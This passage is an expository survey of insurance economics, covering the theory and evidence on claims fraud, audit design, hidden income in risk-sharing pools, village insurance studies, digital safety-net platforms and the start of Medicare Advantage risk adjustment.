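The reinsurers in Anthropelos's model misstate their risks before anyone knows who will have a loss. A member can also lie later, about whether a loss happened and how large it was. Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, divides the theory of such lies into two main approaches. In *costly state verification*, the insurer can pay for an audit to learn the true loss. In *costly state falsification*, the claimant can spend resources to make a false claim look real.

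Dishonest claims more often exaggerate a genuine loss than invent one, according to Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner in *Insurance Claims Fraud*. Such exaggeration is called "soft fraud" or build-up.

### Which losses to audit

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out which losses an insurer should audit when audits are expensive but always reveal the truth. The insurer must pay the same amount for every loss it doesn't audit, because otherwise people would report whichever unaudited loss paid the most. If the insurer can't tell whether a loss happened at all, everyone can collect this payment, so it only offsets part of the premium and might as well be zero. If the insurer can see that an accident happened but not how much damage was done, it can pay a flat sum for every small loss without auditing it.

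The insurer should audit only the largest losses. An audit costs the same for a small loss as for a large one, but a risk-averse person needs the money much more after a large one. Suppose a member with wealth of 100 has an accident with probability 0.2, the damage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 75, and each audit costs 5. The best policy of this kind has a premium of about 5.4. It pays nothing if the damage is below 41, and the full damage minus 3 if it is above 41.

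Townsend used the same model to explain why firms borrow by promising a fixed repayment. Lenders then have to examine a firm's finances only if it says it can't pay.

An insurer could instead audit only claims above a threshold and pay smaller ones in full. Müller and colleagues warn that this becomes very ineffective once customers or repair shops learn the threshold.

### Payments that reward extra damage

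The jump in payouts under the example policy is dangerous because it can reward customers for causing more damage. A customer with damage of 35 gets nothing, but would get 38 after destroying another 6 worth of property. An audit would confirm the damage but might not show who caused it.

To remove this temptation, the payment must never rise by more than the loss does. It should also never fall as the loss rises, or people would hide part of their losses. An ordinary deductible meets both conditions, but the insurer then has to spend 5 auditing some claims worth less than 5.

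Ghossoub, Zhu and Chong (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Peer-to-Peer Risk Sharing with Robust Distortion Risk Measures*, apply this "no-sabotage condition" to pools without an insurer. When the total loss rises, each member's payment must not fall, and it must not rise by more than the total does. They write that no member then has an incentive to misreport a loss. Members indeed can't gain by hiding a loss or causing a real one, but a member who can invent a loss for free may still gain. An equal split between two members, for example, meets the condition but rewards a member who fakes a loss, so the pool needs audits to prevent false claims.

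### Why audits should be random

An insurer doesn't need to audit every large claim. If cheats would be strictly worse off when they are sure to be caught, the insurer can skip a few audits at random and cheating will still leave them worse off on average. Townsend used this argument to show that random audits can be better for both sides, and called the result a major criticism of the model with fixed rules.

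Suppose a policy pays 100 for a loss, the fine for a false claim is 50, and an audit costs 10. If the insurer audits a fraction q of claims, a risk-neutral person who makes a false claim expects to gain

100(1 − q) − 50q,

which is zero when q is two-thirds. The insurer therefore spends an average of 6.67 per claim on audits instead of 10.

Larger fines further reduce the number of audits needed. With a fine of 900, the insurer has to audit only one claim in ten. Townsend noted that a painful enough penalty could deter fraud with almost no audits. In practice, auditors make mistakes and people overestimate their losses in good faith, so very large fines would sometimes ruin honest claimants. Such fines would also give anyone caught cheating a strong reason to bribe the auditor.

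Mookherjee and Png showed in 1989 that random audits are best in very general circumstances, and that the insurer should reward claimants whom an audit finds honest. In the example, it could pay 90 for a claim it doesn't audit and 105.6 for one it audits and finds honest. Honest claimants still get 100 on average, but a cheat who escapes an audit gets only 90, so the insurer can audit 64.3% of claims instead of 66.7%. Honest claimants now face a small risk, but if the difference between the two payments is small enough, the saving on audits outweighs it.

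Fagart and Picard (1999), in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, find the best policy when customers' risk aversion doesn't depend on their wealth. The policy pays nothing for damage below a threshold. Above the threshold, the insurer pays the full damage minus a deductible on claims it audits. On claims it doesn't audit, it subtracts an additional deductible, which disappears as the damage becomes very large.

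Similar rules appear in other settings. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024), an organizer divides something among n people who all want as much as possible. The organizer can audit only some of them. People who report a need below a cutoff get a flat amount without an audit, while those who report more face random audits. In the tax model of *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025), taxpayers pay in advance. The collector audits some of them, seizes everything from those whose payment proves wrong, and gives the others a refund.

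### When the insurer can't commit to auditing

An insurer that hasn't committed to auditing would stop if nobody cheated, so some cheating remains, as with false answers on applications. If an audit costs 10 and saves 100 when the claim is false, the market settles where 10% of claims are false. The insurer audits two-thirds of claims, which leaves potential cheats indifferent between honesty and fraud.

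This assumes that the fine goes to the government. If the insurer kept it, audits would be more profitable, and 6.7% of claims would be false.

Picard (1996), in *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud*, studies this problem in a competitive market where insurers can't tell honest customers from opportunists. Honest customers are worse off if insurers can't commit to auditing. Picard suggests that a common agency, which must balance its budget, take over the cost of monitoring. In the example, each audit costs 10, and the table shows the effect of the agency paying 8 of that from insurers' fixed contributions. An insurer then finds an audit worthwhile even when only 2% of claims are false.

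| Per 100 genuine claims | Insurer can commit | Insurer can't commit | Can't commit, but agency pays 8 per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 0 | 11.1 | 2.0 |
| Audits | 66.7 | 74.1 | 68.0 |
| Cost of audits | 667 | 741 | 680 |
| Payments on false claims | 0 | 370 | 68 |
| Total cost of fraud and audits | 667 | 1,111 | 748 |

The cheats gain nothing on average. In the middle column, they collect 370 and pay 370 in fines. Honest customers pay for it all through their premiums.

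Once there are enough opportunists, adding more doesn't increase the number of false claims. With 100 genuine claims, about 11 false ones are filed whether 50 or 500 people are willing to cheat, because insurers would audit every claim if more were false. If only five people are willing to cheat, audits aren't worthwhile, and all five get away with it.

Picard also shows that the cost to honest customers can be large enough to close the market. In the running example, full cover of 75 costs a low-risk member 15 if there is no fraud, and the member would pay up to 19. If insurers can't commit to an audit policy and opportunists are numerous, the premium exceeds 19 once an audit costs more than about 16. With a fine of 50, an insurer that could commit would need to audit only about half of its claims to deter fraud, and could charge about 16.6.

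Such a commitment is hard to make binding. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that when audits are random, outsiders can't easily tell whether the auditor is following the promised rule. They also may not see how hard the auditor is trying.

### False claims in a market with hidden risk

An insurer may face false claims and hidden risk at the same time. Boyer and Peter's *Insurance Fraud in a Rothschild–Stiglitz World* combines the two problems.

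In the running example, separating customers by risk can make the problem of false claims worse. The separate policies give low-risk customers only 12.9 of cover. If an audit costs 5 and insurers can't commit to auditing in advance, they have little reason to check such small claims. Audits break even when 39% of claims on the low-risk policy are false, compared with 6.7% on the full-cover policy.

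If there are enough opportunists, low-risk customers go without insurance. Their premium would have to rise from 2.6 to 4.2, making the policy worth slightly less to an honest low-risk customer than no insurance (8.99 against 9). Selling them more cover would make audits more worthwhile, but it would also attract high-risk customers, whose own policy has become more expensive because of fraud.

### Auditing by warning signs

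Insurers usually choose claims to audit by looking for warning signs rather than at random, and they send suspicious claims to a special investigation unit. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, explain how this fits the theory of random audits. The insurer follows a fixed rule, but claimants can't fully control which signs it will see, so the audit is random from their point of view.

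In the model, customers differ in how guilty they would feel about making a false claim. They cheat if the expected gain outweighs this guilt, so a higher chance of detection deters more of them. The insurer ranks every combination of signs by how much more often it appears in false claims than in genuine ones, and audits all claims whose combination ranks above a cutoff.

The insurer whose data Dionne and colleagues used paid an average of €1,284 per claim and spent €280 on each audit. If it cared only about the money an audit would save, it would audit claims with at least a 22% chance of being false. About 8% of its claims were false, so a claim would reach 22% only if the signs in it were at least 3.2 times as common in false claims as in genuine ones.

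Dionne and colleagues prove that the cutoff should generally be lower than this when audits deter fraud. The insurer should investigate some claims even when it expects the investigation to cost more than it saves on them, because this discourages other people from cheating. They conclude that an investigation unit shouldn't be a profit center, since it would then drop these cases. Investigators also shouldn't get the same bonus for every cheat they catch, or they would concentrate on the groups of customers where cheats are easiest to find. The bonus should be larger for groups where successful audits are rarer.

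The researchers applied the model to car theft and collision claims at a large European insurer. They compared 673 files with established or suspected fraud with 1,129 that appeared honest, and found 13 useful warning signs. Each sign can be present or absent, which gives 8,192 combinations. With the best cutoff, the insurer would audit 67% of false claims but only 4% of genuine ones. It would audit about 9% of all claims, and 58% of those audits would find fraud.

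The insurer received about 500,000 claims in the period, and false ones cost it €51 million. Dionne and colleagues estimate that the audits would save €21 million after their own costs, or 41% of the cost of fraud. Auditing the same number of claims at random would cost about €13 million and stop less than €5 million in false payments. Auditing every claim would cost €140 million.

The €21 million saving is the model's prediction, and the insurer did not test the policy. The estimate could be too high because it counts suspected fraud as fraud and assumes that investigators always discover the truth. But it also leaves out any deterrent effect, which could make it too low. The rule works less well if cheats learn to hide the signs of fraud, though the insurer should still use a cutoff as long as the signs help identify fraud.

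The best cutoff also depends on who makes the claim. Among customers whose cars had only third-party insurance, 10% of claims were false, and the insurer should audit 16% of all claims. In a group with neither this nor another risk characteristic, about 6% of claims were false, and the insurer should audit about 6%. Honest customers in the first group would be investigated more often because others in the group had made false claims.

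The best audit policy still leaves a third of false claims unaudited. Müller and colleagues similarly find in their own model that an insurer minimizing its costs doesn't necessarily try to eliminate fraud.

### When claimants can fake the evidence

Some false claims would survive an audit because the claimant has paid to make them look real, for instance by having medical treatment they don't need. When claimants can do this, deterring all exaggeration may cost more than it is worth. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) introduced a model of this problem, and Crocker and Morgan applied it to insurance in 1998.

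Suppose the insurer can see that an accident happened but not how much damage it did. Exaggerating the damage by z costs the claimant z²/20, and the policy pays a fixed share of each extra unit claimed. If that share is 80%, the claimant exaggerates until another unit would cost 0.8, which happens when z is 8. Suppose also that bearing a fraction f of the uncertainty about the damage is as bad for the claimant as losing 20f².

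| Share of each extra unit that the policy pays | Exaggeration | Cost of faking it | Cost of the remaining risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.25 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 80% | 8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 100% | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A small exaggeration costs the claimant almost nothing, so the only policy that keeps everyone honest pays the same amount whatever the damage. That policy leaves the claimant with all the risk and is the worst of the four. The best policy pays 80% of each extra unit and allows an exaggeration of 8.

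The insurer knows that everyone adds 8, so it treats a claim of 58 as damage of 50 and sets its payments accordingly. Claimants have to exaggerate because the insurer assumes they will. Someone who honestly claimed 50 would get 6.4 less than everyone else with the same damage.

The revelation principle still holds, in that the insurer could get everyone to report truthfully, but the waste would be the same. The insurer would ask for the true damage and promise to pay what the exaggerated claim would have brought, but only if the claimant then produced false evidence for another 8.

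In other cases, Lacker and Weinberg show conditions under which it is best to rule out falsification altogether. Suppose exaggerating a loss costs the claimant 30 cents per dollar, however large the exaggeration. A policy that pays 30 cents for each extra dollar claimed gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. If it paid more, everyone would claim the maximum, and the insurer would learn nothing from their claims.

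Crocker and Tennyson (1999), in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, tested the theory on settlements for car accident injuries. The theory predicts that insurers trying to discourage exaggeration will underpay claims by more when the type of injury is easier to exaggerate, and the settlements fit this prediction. People with genuine injuries of these types presumably receive less, unless they exaggerate too.

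Claimants can also make audits more expensive, as *Hardball and the soft touch* (Bond and Crocker, 1997) examines. In the earlier example with a payment of 100, if claimants could raise the cost of an audit from 10 to 20, an insurer that couldn't commit to audits in advance would tolerate false claims until they made up 20% of all claims.

### Bribed appraisers

Insurers often rely on an appraiser, a doctor or someone else to judge a loss, and the customer may be able to bribe that person. *Multilateral Risk-Sharing with Manipulation* (Antler, 2015) gives an example with two people, Kate and Bruce, who will each lose 100 if a bad event happens. Insurers pay both of them if an appraiser reports the event, and either can bribe the appraiser for 90 to report it falsely. Each would have a reason to pay the bribe if their cover were worth more than 90, so it seems that insurers could safely sell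 each of them 90 of cover.

But Bruce can secretly promise Kate a small sum if the appraiser reports the event. Kate now gains slightly more than 90 from a false report, so she pays the bribe, and Bruce collects 90 for almost nothing. Insurers that expect such agreements won't sell both of them that much cover. They could sell 90 to Kate alone, but if Bruce then asked for cover, they would have to suspect that he was about to make a deal with her.

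Antler applies the model to reinsurance, where several insurers may be able to influence a report that all their contracts depend on. As more insurers become able to influence the report, the amount of cover they can safely buy first falls and then rises. Raising the cost of manipulation doesn't remove the problem, even when the cost is high enough that full cover would be nearly safe if there were no side agreements.

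Alger and Ma (2003) consider patients who collude with their treatment providers. An insurer that can't tell honest providers from collusive ones should deter collusion only if collusion is likely enough. Deterring it requires writing the contract as if every provider were collusive, which wastes money if most are honest. Sometimes the best contract gives patients more treatment than they need instead of cash.

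### Detected fraud, estimated fraud and field evidence

Counts of detected fraud depend on how hard insurers look for it. British insurers uncovered 139,000 dishonest claims worth almost £1 billion in 2011, according to Association of British Insurers figures cited by Müller and colleagues, who add that the number of undiscovered cases is assumed to be substantially higher. If insurers audited more, detected fraud could rise while actual fraud fell.

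Dionne and colleagues used data from one insurer, whose staff had referred 857 claims to investigators, who found established or suspected fraud in 673. In a random sample of 1,000 claims that the insurer had thought were honest, 55 contained some indication of fraud. A suspicion isn't proof, though, so any estimate of undetected fraud depends on how much evidence researchers require before they count a claim as fraudulent.

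Claims data can reveal opportunism without proof that any single claim is false. Lammers and Schiller (2010) cite a study by Dionne and Gagné of Canadian car insurance with replacement-cost cover. If the car is stolen within about two years of purchase, this cover pays for a new one rather than the value of the old one. Owners with this cover reported more thefts of the whole car, but only in one year of ownership.

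The pattern points to fraud because two innocent explanations don't fit it well. If these owners had become careless, thieves should also have taken more wheels and radios from their cars, but those thefts did not increase. If the cover had attracted people whose cars were more likely to be stolen, they should have had more thefts every year. The incentive to fake a theft is greatest just before the cover expires, when the old car has lost the most value and the owner could still get a new one.

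Research on claims fraud emphasizes consumers' ethics and attitudes as well as money, according to *Moral, social, and economic dimensions of insurance claims fraud*. Müller and colleagues cite a finding that customers who have experienced delays or underpayment are more likely to cheat, so an insurer that underpays to discourage exaggerated claims may provoke some of them. Zanghieri finds that the price of mandatory cover affects people's willingness to defraud insurers. Changes in the job market also affect fraud, partly by weakening the deterrent effect of social norms. Dionne and Wang found that fraud in car theft insurance in Taiwan rises during recessions and falls when the economy is growing.

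Boyer and Peter cite a 2002 study by Tennyson and Salsas-Forn, which found that in practice insurers choose their audits rationally and that the audits detect and deter fraud.

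## Reporting income and losses year after year

An insurer that deals with a customer only once has to rely on audits to discourage false claims. If the two expect to deal with each other for years, the insurer can also respond to each claim by offering the customer worse terms later. People who really need help now will accept those terms, while people who are only pretending have less reason to. In 1982, Robert Townsend worked out this idea for relationships with a fixed end. Edward Green extended it to open-ended relationships in 1987, and Thomas and Worrall's *Income Fluctuations and Asymmetric Information* did the same in 1990.

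### A two-year example

*Digital Safety Nets* (Karaivanov, Mojon and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-year example. Each year, a member's income is either 5 or 1, with even odds, and only the member sees it. A member who consumes c in a year gets a utility of ln(c). The pool can save and borrow without interest and must break even on average.

If incomes were public, members would pay in 2 when they had 5 and receive 2 when they had 1, so they would always consume 3. When incomes are private, everyone would claim to have 1 under that rule. The pool can't prevent this in the second year, because there is no later year in which it could give less to members who claimed 1. Second-year payments therefore can't depend on second-year income, but they can depend on what the member reported in the first year. The best contract is as follows.

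| First-year report | Transfer in year 1 | Transfer in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 5 | −1.8 | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| Income of 1 | +0.9 | −0.2 | +0.7 |

A member with 5 who claims to have 1 receives 2.7 more in the first year and 1.3 less in the second. The lie brings in 1.4 overall, but the extra money comes in the first year, when the member is already well off. The liar has 5.9 to consume in the first year and then either 4.8 or 0.8, while an honest member has 3.2 and then either 6.1 or 2.1. Both choices give almost the same expected utility, about 2.44, so honesty is a best choice.

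The contract is designed to give people who report an income of 1 their help too early. They consume 1.9 in the first year and would like to save some of it in case their income is low again. The pool doesn't let them, because the chance to save would be worth even more to someone who falsely reported 1.

The next table shows the constant yearly consumption that would be worth as much to a member as each arrangement.

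| Arrangement | Equivalent constant consumption |
|---|---|
| No saving or sharing | 2.24 |
| Saving alone | 2.37 |
| Saving and borrowing | 2.40 |
| Pool, incomes private and members free to leave | 2.52 |
| Pool, incomes private | 2.55 |
| Pool, incomes public but members free to leave | 2.75 |
| Full insurance | 3.00 |

### Why inequality grows without limit

A pool with no end date can make each report affect all of a member's future terms. Theorists summarize those terms in one number, v, the expected lifetime utility that the pool has promised the member. A member who reports a low income receives money now but gets a lower v, while one who reports a high income pays money now and gets a higher v.

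Let C(v) be the least it costs the pool to keep a promise of v. The pool can make a member slightly better off by raising next year's promise by the same amount after every possible report. This doesn't affect honesty, because it makes every report equally more attractive. If the interest rate just offsets members' impatience, it follows that

C′(v) = the expected value of C′(v′),

where v′ is next year's promise and C′ is the cost of providing a little more utility. This cost is high for rich members and close to zero for very poor ones, to whom a small sum makes a large difference.

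C′ is therefore never negative, and on average it neither rises nor falls. By a standard theorem in probability, such a quantity must eventually settle at some value. That value must be zero, because C′ can't settle at a positive number while the pool has to keep raising and lowering promises to keep members honest. If utility has no lower bound, as with the logarithm, each member's promised utility therefore falls without bound, with probability 1. In Green's version, where risk aversion doesn't depend on wealth, each member's consumption drifts steadily downward.

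The average claim on the pool can stay the same even as almost every member becomes poor, because a few become extremely rich. In a simplified example, each member's claim rises or falls by 20% every year with equal probability. After 100 years, the average claim is unchanged, but a member with 50 good years and 50 bad ones has only 13% of what they started with. The luckiest 3% of members hold more than half of the total.

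In *On Efficient Distribution With Private Information*, Atkeson and Lucas (1992) found the same pattern in a whole economy. In their model, people have private information about how much they want to consume at a given time, rather than about their income. Under an efficient arrangement, inequality keeps growing, and a shrinking share of the population receives a growing share of the resources.

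Members would still choose this arrangement at the start, because it gives them the best insurance available and the worst outcomes are far off. But it works only if they can never leave. A member whose promised utility has fallen far enough would do better alone, so if members can leave, the pool can no longer threaten anyone with such poor terms.

### When members can save and borrow in secret

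The contract in the two-year example depends on the timing of payments. If members can secretly save and borrow at the pool's interest rate of zero, a member with an income of 5 can claim to have 1, collect 0.9 and save about 2. Lying is then worth 2.83, compared with 2.44 for honesty, so everyone reports an income of 1 and the pool loses 0.7 per member.

Franklin Allen showed in 1985 that no contract can avoid this problem. If the interest rate is r, the present value of a series of transfers is

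τ₁ + τ₂/(1 + r) + τ₃/(1 + r)² + …,

where τ₁ is the transfer in the first year, and so on. Someone who can save and borrow at r can turn any series of payments into any other with the same present value. Members therefore choose whichever report has the highest present value, whatever their real income. To keep them honest, the pool has to give every report the same present value, which must be zero if it is to break even. It can lend to members who have had a bad year, but it can't give them anything. In the example, the pool becomes a bank and its value to members falls from 2.55 to 2.40.

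People often find it easier to hide savings than to borrow in secret. Cole and Kocherlakota (2001), in *Efficient Allocations with Hidden Income and Hidden Storage*, study members who can save secretly but not borrow. The pool then has more contracts to choose from, because members who can't borrow prefer to receive money early, when they can either spend it or save it. Members whose income is temporarily low prefer this most strongly, while those whose income is temporarily high care more about the total.

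The pool could use this difference to tell members with high and low incomes apart, but only by giving the higher total to those with high income, and insurance requires giving it to those with low income. If people who reported low income received a higher total, those with high income would also report low income and save the money. The pool can do no better than give everyone the same total, so it again offers nothing that members couldn't get by lending to one another.

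This result requires that incomes be independent across people and years, and that people not become more averse to a given gamble as they get richer. Members' savings must also be large enough to finance all the loans. Cole and Kocherlakota show that this holds if savings earn a high enough return or if the worst possible income is bad enough, since people then save as a precaution. It always holds if the pool can borrow from outside at the same interest rate. In the two-year example, members with 5 save 1.4 and members with 1 borrow only 0.3, so there is plenty to lend. An earlier version, *A Microfoundation for Incomplete Security Markets* (Cole, 1997), says that the return may be too low to offset people's impatience, but only slightly.

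Some insurance becomes possible again if the future is uncertain for everyone. In *Private Information and Aggregate Risk Sharing* (Duncan 2016), all members face the same risk of a recession in the second period. Those who falsely reported a low income have secret savings, so they mind this risk less than people who are really poor. The pool can give people who report low incomes a safer position than they would choose for themselves. Because this protection is worth more to the honest poor than to liars, the pool can help the poor a little without encouraging false reports. But it also has to stop members from trading the protection away.

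Kinnan (2011), in *Distinguishing barriers to insurance in Thai villages*, reports Doepke and Townsend's finding that secret savings hardly reduce the insurance a pool can offer if they earn very little interest. Cash hidden at home is therefore a smaller threat than a hidden bank account that pays interest.

### Car insurance and the losses drivers hide

Car insurers often raise a customer's premium after a claim, a practice called experience rating. As in the two-year example, the customer gets help now in exchange for worse terms later.

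Suppose a policy has a deductible of $300, and a claim of any size adds $150 to the premium in each of the next three years. At an interest rate of 5%, the extra premiums have a present value of $408. If the damage is L, a claim brings in L − $300 and costs $408, so the driver should make one only if the damage exceeds $708. A driver with $600 of damage should pay for the repair instead of making a claim.

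For small losses, a claim is in effect an expensive loan. The driver with $600 of damage would receive $300 now and repay $450 over three years, an interest rate of about 23%. Some drivers who have no savings and can't borrow more cheaply may still take it. The extra premium doesn't depend on the size of the claim, so the policy still insures drivers against large losses. A driver with $3,000 of damage receives about $2,290 more than they will repay.

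How much a driver hides depends on how much a claim would add to their future premiums. Someone who already pays the highest premium, or who is about to give up driving, should report every loss above $300. So should someone who can switch to a competitor that won't find out about the claim. If a second claim would raise the premium by more than the first did, drivers who have already made one claim should hide more.

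Experience rating also discourages small false claims without an audit. Inventing $600 of damage brings in $300 and costs $408 in higher premiums. But experience rating doesn't discourage someone who is going to claim anyway from exaggerating, because a larger claim doesn't raise the premium more.

Claims can fall after an insurer introduces such a scheme because people drive more carefully or because they hide more losses. Suppose drivers have 300 accidents a year, with damage spread evenly between $0 and $3,000. Without the extra premium, they report every loss above $300 and make 270 claims. With it, they would make about 229 claims if they drove as before but hid losses below $708, or if they still reported everything above $300 but had 15% fewer accidents.

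The sizes of the claims show whether drivers are hiding losses or driving more carefully. If they are hiding losses, claims below $708 disappear but there are still 229 above it. If they are driving more carefully, claims of all sizes become rarer and only about 195 are above $708. Accidents that someone else reports are another check, because the driver can't hide them.

In their study of Dutch car insurance, Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil treated how carefully people drive and which losses they report as separate choices. They predicted how experience rating should affect the timing and size of claims, and found evidence that drivers respond to these incentives, which much of the earlier research had failed to find. Because drivers may respond by reporting fewer of their losses, a fall in the total number of claims is weak evidence that roads are safer.

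### Hidden income in Thai villages

Hidden income could also explain why villagers who share risk informally are only partly protected. The main alternatives are limited commitment, in which people who do well leave instead of paying, and moral hazard, in which people who expect help work less. Under all three, consumption rises and falls somewhat with income, so Kinnan looked for a prediction on which they differ.

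The test compares two households that consumed the same amount last year but had different incomes. If the village can see incomes, it can control consumption directly, and last year's consumption reflects everything about a household's past that matters for its current share. Last year's income then adds nothing to a prediction of this year's consumption. If incomes are hidden, last year's income does improve the prediction because, as in the two-year example, a household that reports a low income gets much of its help at once and pays for it in later years. The household with the lower income last year should therefore consume less this year.

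A household that can save but cannot borrow or get help from neighbors would show the opposite pattern. A very low income last year might have forced it to consume less than it wanted, so its consumption should recover.

Kinnan used monthly interviews with 531 households in 16 villages between 1999 and 2005. Insurance within the villages reduced the effect of a household's income on its consumption by an estimated 40–60%. But among households that consumed the same amount in one year, those with 10% higher income that year consumed about 0.4% more the next. This fits hidden income, and none of the other explanations can fully account for why insurance falls short.

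The effect is small, and errors in measuring consumption could produce a similar one. Kinnan used consumption from two years earlier to correct for random errors, which roughly halved the effect. Kinnan also compared crops with livestock, assuming that neighbors can see a field more easily than they can count animals or spot sick ones. Livestock income had relatively more influence on consumption in the same year, and crop income on consumption in the next. The theory predicts this if the village makes people pay later for reporting losses that are hard to check. The difference was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin.

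Limited commitment also failed a separate test. Under this explanation, households that could credibly threaten to leave get a new deal based on their current income, so their earlier consumption should not help predict what they consume now. These should be the households whose consumption grew fastest, but their earlier consumption still strongly predicted their current consumption. The published article, Kinnan (2021), reaches the same conclusions with a test that allows for more kinds of measurement error and for differences between individuals.

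The theory behind the test assumes that neighbors can see one another's savings. Kinnan defends this assumption by noting that many villagers save in groups or through village funds that a committee oversees. The results also suggest that villagers can't secretly save at the village's own interest rate, because Allen's argument implies that if they could, they would have no insurance from one another.

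### Paying to hide income in Kenya

In *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, Jakiela and Ozier (2015) tested directly whether people give up money to keep income secret. They ran sessions averaging 83 people in 26 villages in western Kenya. Each person privately received either 80 or 180 shillings and could invest any part of it. A coin toss decided whether the investment paid back five times the amount or nothing, so each shilling invested returned 2.5 shillings on average.

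Some participants had to announce at the end how much they had invested and whether they had won, but not how much they had kept. Someone with 180 shillings could therefore appear to have only 80 by investing no more than 80. This cost a person who would otherwise have invested 100 an average of 30 shillings.

Women with 180 shillings were about 10 percentage points more likely to invest 80 or less if they faced an announcement. The difference was 42 percentage points among women with close relatives at the session. A husband's presence had no clear effect, and men showed no such tendency.

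Other participants could pay a randomly chosen price of 10 to 60 shillings to avoid the announcement. Of those who could afford it, 30% paid, giving up an average of 15% of their earnings. From all these choices, Jakiela and Ozier estimate that women expect to hand over about 4% of any income that others can see, and 8% if relatives are watching.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with the prices people paid. At a rate of 4.5%, paying the average price of 29 shillings makes sense only for someone with at least 650 shillings to hide, but average earnings were 240 shillings. In the model, randomness in people's choices accounts for the difference, but some people may face much more pressure than average. The researchers found no sign that participants were simply avoiding attention.

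The money was also a windfall, and participants could not arrange to share risks. The experiment therefore shows that some people will pay to hide income from relatives and neighbors, but not how they would behave in a pool that rewarded honest reports. In villages where women hid more, households were poorer and wages were lower. Pressure to share may hold back investment, but poverty may also make people rely more on sharing.

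### Digital safety nets

Family and neighbors can't insure everyone, especially people who have moved away from them. Karaivanov and colleagues propose digital platforms on which strangers could insure one another's incomes. Members would report their incomes through an app, and a program would collect contributions and make payments under rules everyone had accepted in advance.

The first problem the technology is meant to solve is broken promises. Members would pay into an escrow account that the program controls and they can't empty. In one example, two members with incomes of 54,000 and 42,000 baht each deposit a quarter. The next year the first earns only 12,000 and receives both deposits, for a total of 36,000. The second earns 90,000 and keeps all of it, so nobody has to pay after a good year. The platform could also exclude members who break the rules. In Alibaba's mutual health scheme,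 members who didn't pay could similarly lose access to the Alipay payment service.

Escrow has limits because a deposit causes the most hardship when income is already low. People may then refuse to pay for protection against another bad year.

Some people hide income because they fear that the government or their neighbors will take it. Encryption is meant to address this fear by keeping reports private. A program can calculate payments from encrypted reports without revealing them to anyone, and can add up a village's reports to show only the total. Hiding members' reports from one another also helps when honesty is a member's best choice only on average over what the others might report.

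The platform still cannot observe what a member really earned. The program can record every past report and enforce later payments, but members will report honestly only if the contract makes honesty their best choice, as in the two-year example. That example also assumes that only the platform can save. If members could secretly save elsewhere on equal terms, the results of Allen and of Cole and Kocherlakota would apply to an app just as they do to a village.

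Karaivanov and colleagues estimate the gains from the platform for 140 rural Thai households that ran small businesses and had few family connections. A household that could only save would pay about 300,000 baht to join permanently, roughly five times the median household's yearly consumption of 59,000 baht. A household that could also borrow would pay about 215,000 baht. Much of the gain comes from investment, because the platform lets households build up their businesses quickly instead of remaining too poor to expand.

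These figures come from a simulation, not a trial. The simulation assumes that households are quite risk-averse, but the gains remain large if they are less so. The platform is supposed to break even on average across a very large population. In the simulation, though, most of the 140 households received more than they paid in, and only four were net contributors every year. The platform could run a deficit with a particular group like this one.

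The most important assumption is that the platform can see members' incomes. The estimates allow for members who leave after a good year, but not for members who lie about having had one. In the two-year example, the value of a member's consumption is 2.37 with saving alone. A platform that can see incomes but can't stop members from leaving raises it to 2.75. If incomes are also hidden, the platform raises it only to 2.52, so about 60% of the gain disappears.

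It is unclear which problem matters more in Thailand. Kinnan found signs of hidden income among villagers who already insured one another. Earlier, Karaivanov and Townsend found that rural households typically behaved as if they could only save, or save and borrow. The two findings may partly describe different people, since households without relatives in the village generally don't belong to networks of neighbors who help each other. But if those households joined a platform, they would have the same reason as anyone else to report a bad year.

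## When insurers report their customers' health to a common fund

Some insurers collect their money from a common fund instead of charging each customer for their own risk. Suppose the fund in the running example pays 26.25 per customer, the average cost when half of customers are high-risk. An insurer gains 11.25 on each low-risk customer and loses 11.25 on each high-risk one, so it has a reason to attract low-risk customers and deter high-risk ones. *Risk adjustment* removes that reason by paying 15 for a low-risk customer and 37.5 for a high-risk one. But the fund relies on the insurer's reports, and the insurer can now collect an extra 22.5 by reporting a low-risk customer as high-risk. This is the reverse of the earlier case, where customers chose their own policies and high-risk people had a reason to pass as low-risk.

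### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

The US government insures people aged 65 and over, and some younger disabled people, through Medicare. In traditional Medicare, it pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a fixed amount per member, and the insurers pay for the care. By 2025, 34.9 million people, 55% of those eligible, had chosen Medicare Advantage, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress.

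CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, uses traditional Medicare's records to estimate how much a person's age, sex and diagnoses in one year add to the cost of their care in the next. It scales these estimates into coefficients that add up to 1 for an average person. Insurers then submit their own members' diagnoses, which must come from a hospital or a face-to-face visit and be supported by the medical record. CMS adds up each member's coefficients to get a *risk score*, then multiplies it by the insurer's base rate, the payment for an average person, to get the payment for that member.

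KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, whose insurer has a base rate of $12,000 a year. He scores 0.396 for his age and sex, 0.166 for diabetes, 0.360 for heart failure and 0.112 for having both, which adds up to 1.034. CMS divides this by 1.067, because average scores have risen since it estimated the coefficients, and takes off 5.9% to allow for private insurers' fuller records. The insurer receives $10,943 a year. If it searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, his score rises by 0.186 before these adjustments and the payment rises by 18%, to $12,911.

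### Healthy people the score misses

An insurer has less reason to avoid people with diabetes if it receives the average cost of treating them. But some people with diabetes cost much less than others with the same risk score, and an insurer that attracts them still gains. MedPAC calls this favorable selection. It can happen without any effort by insurers, for example if people who seldom see a doctor are more likely to join.

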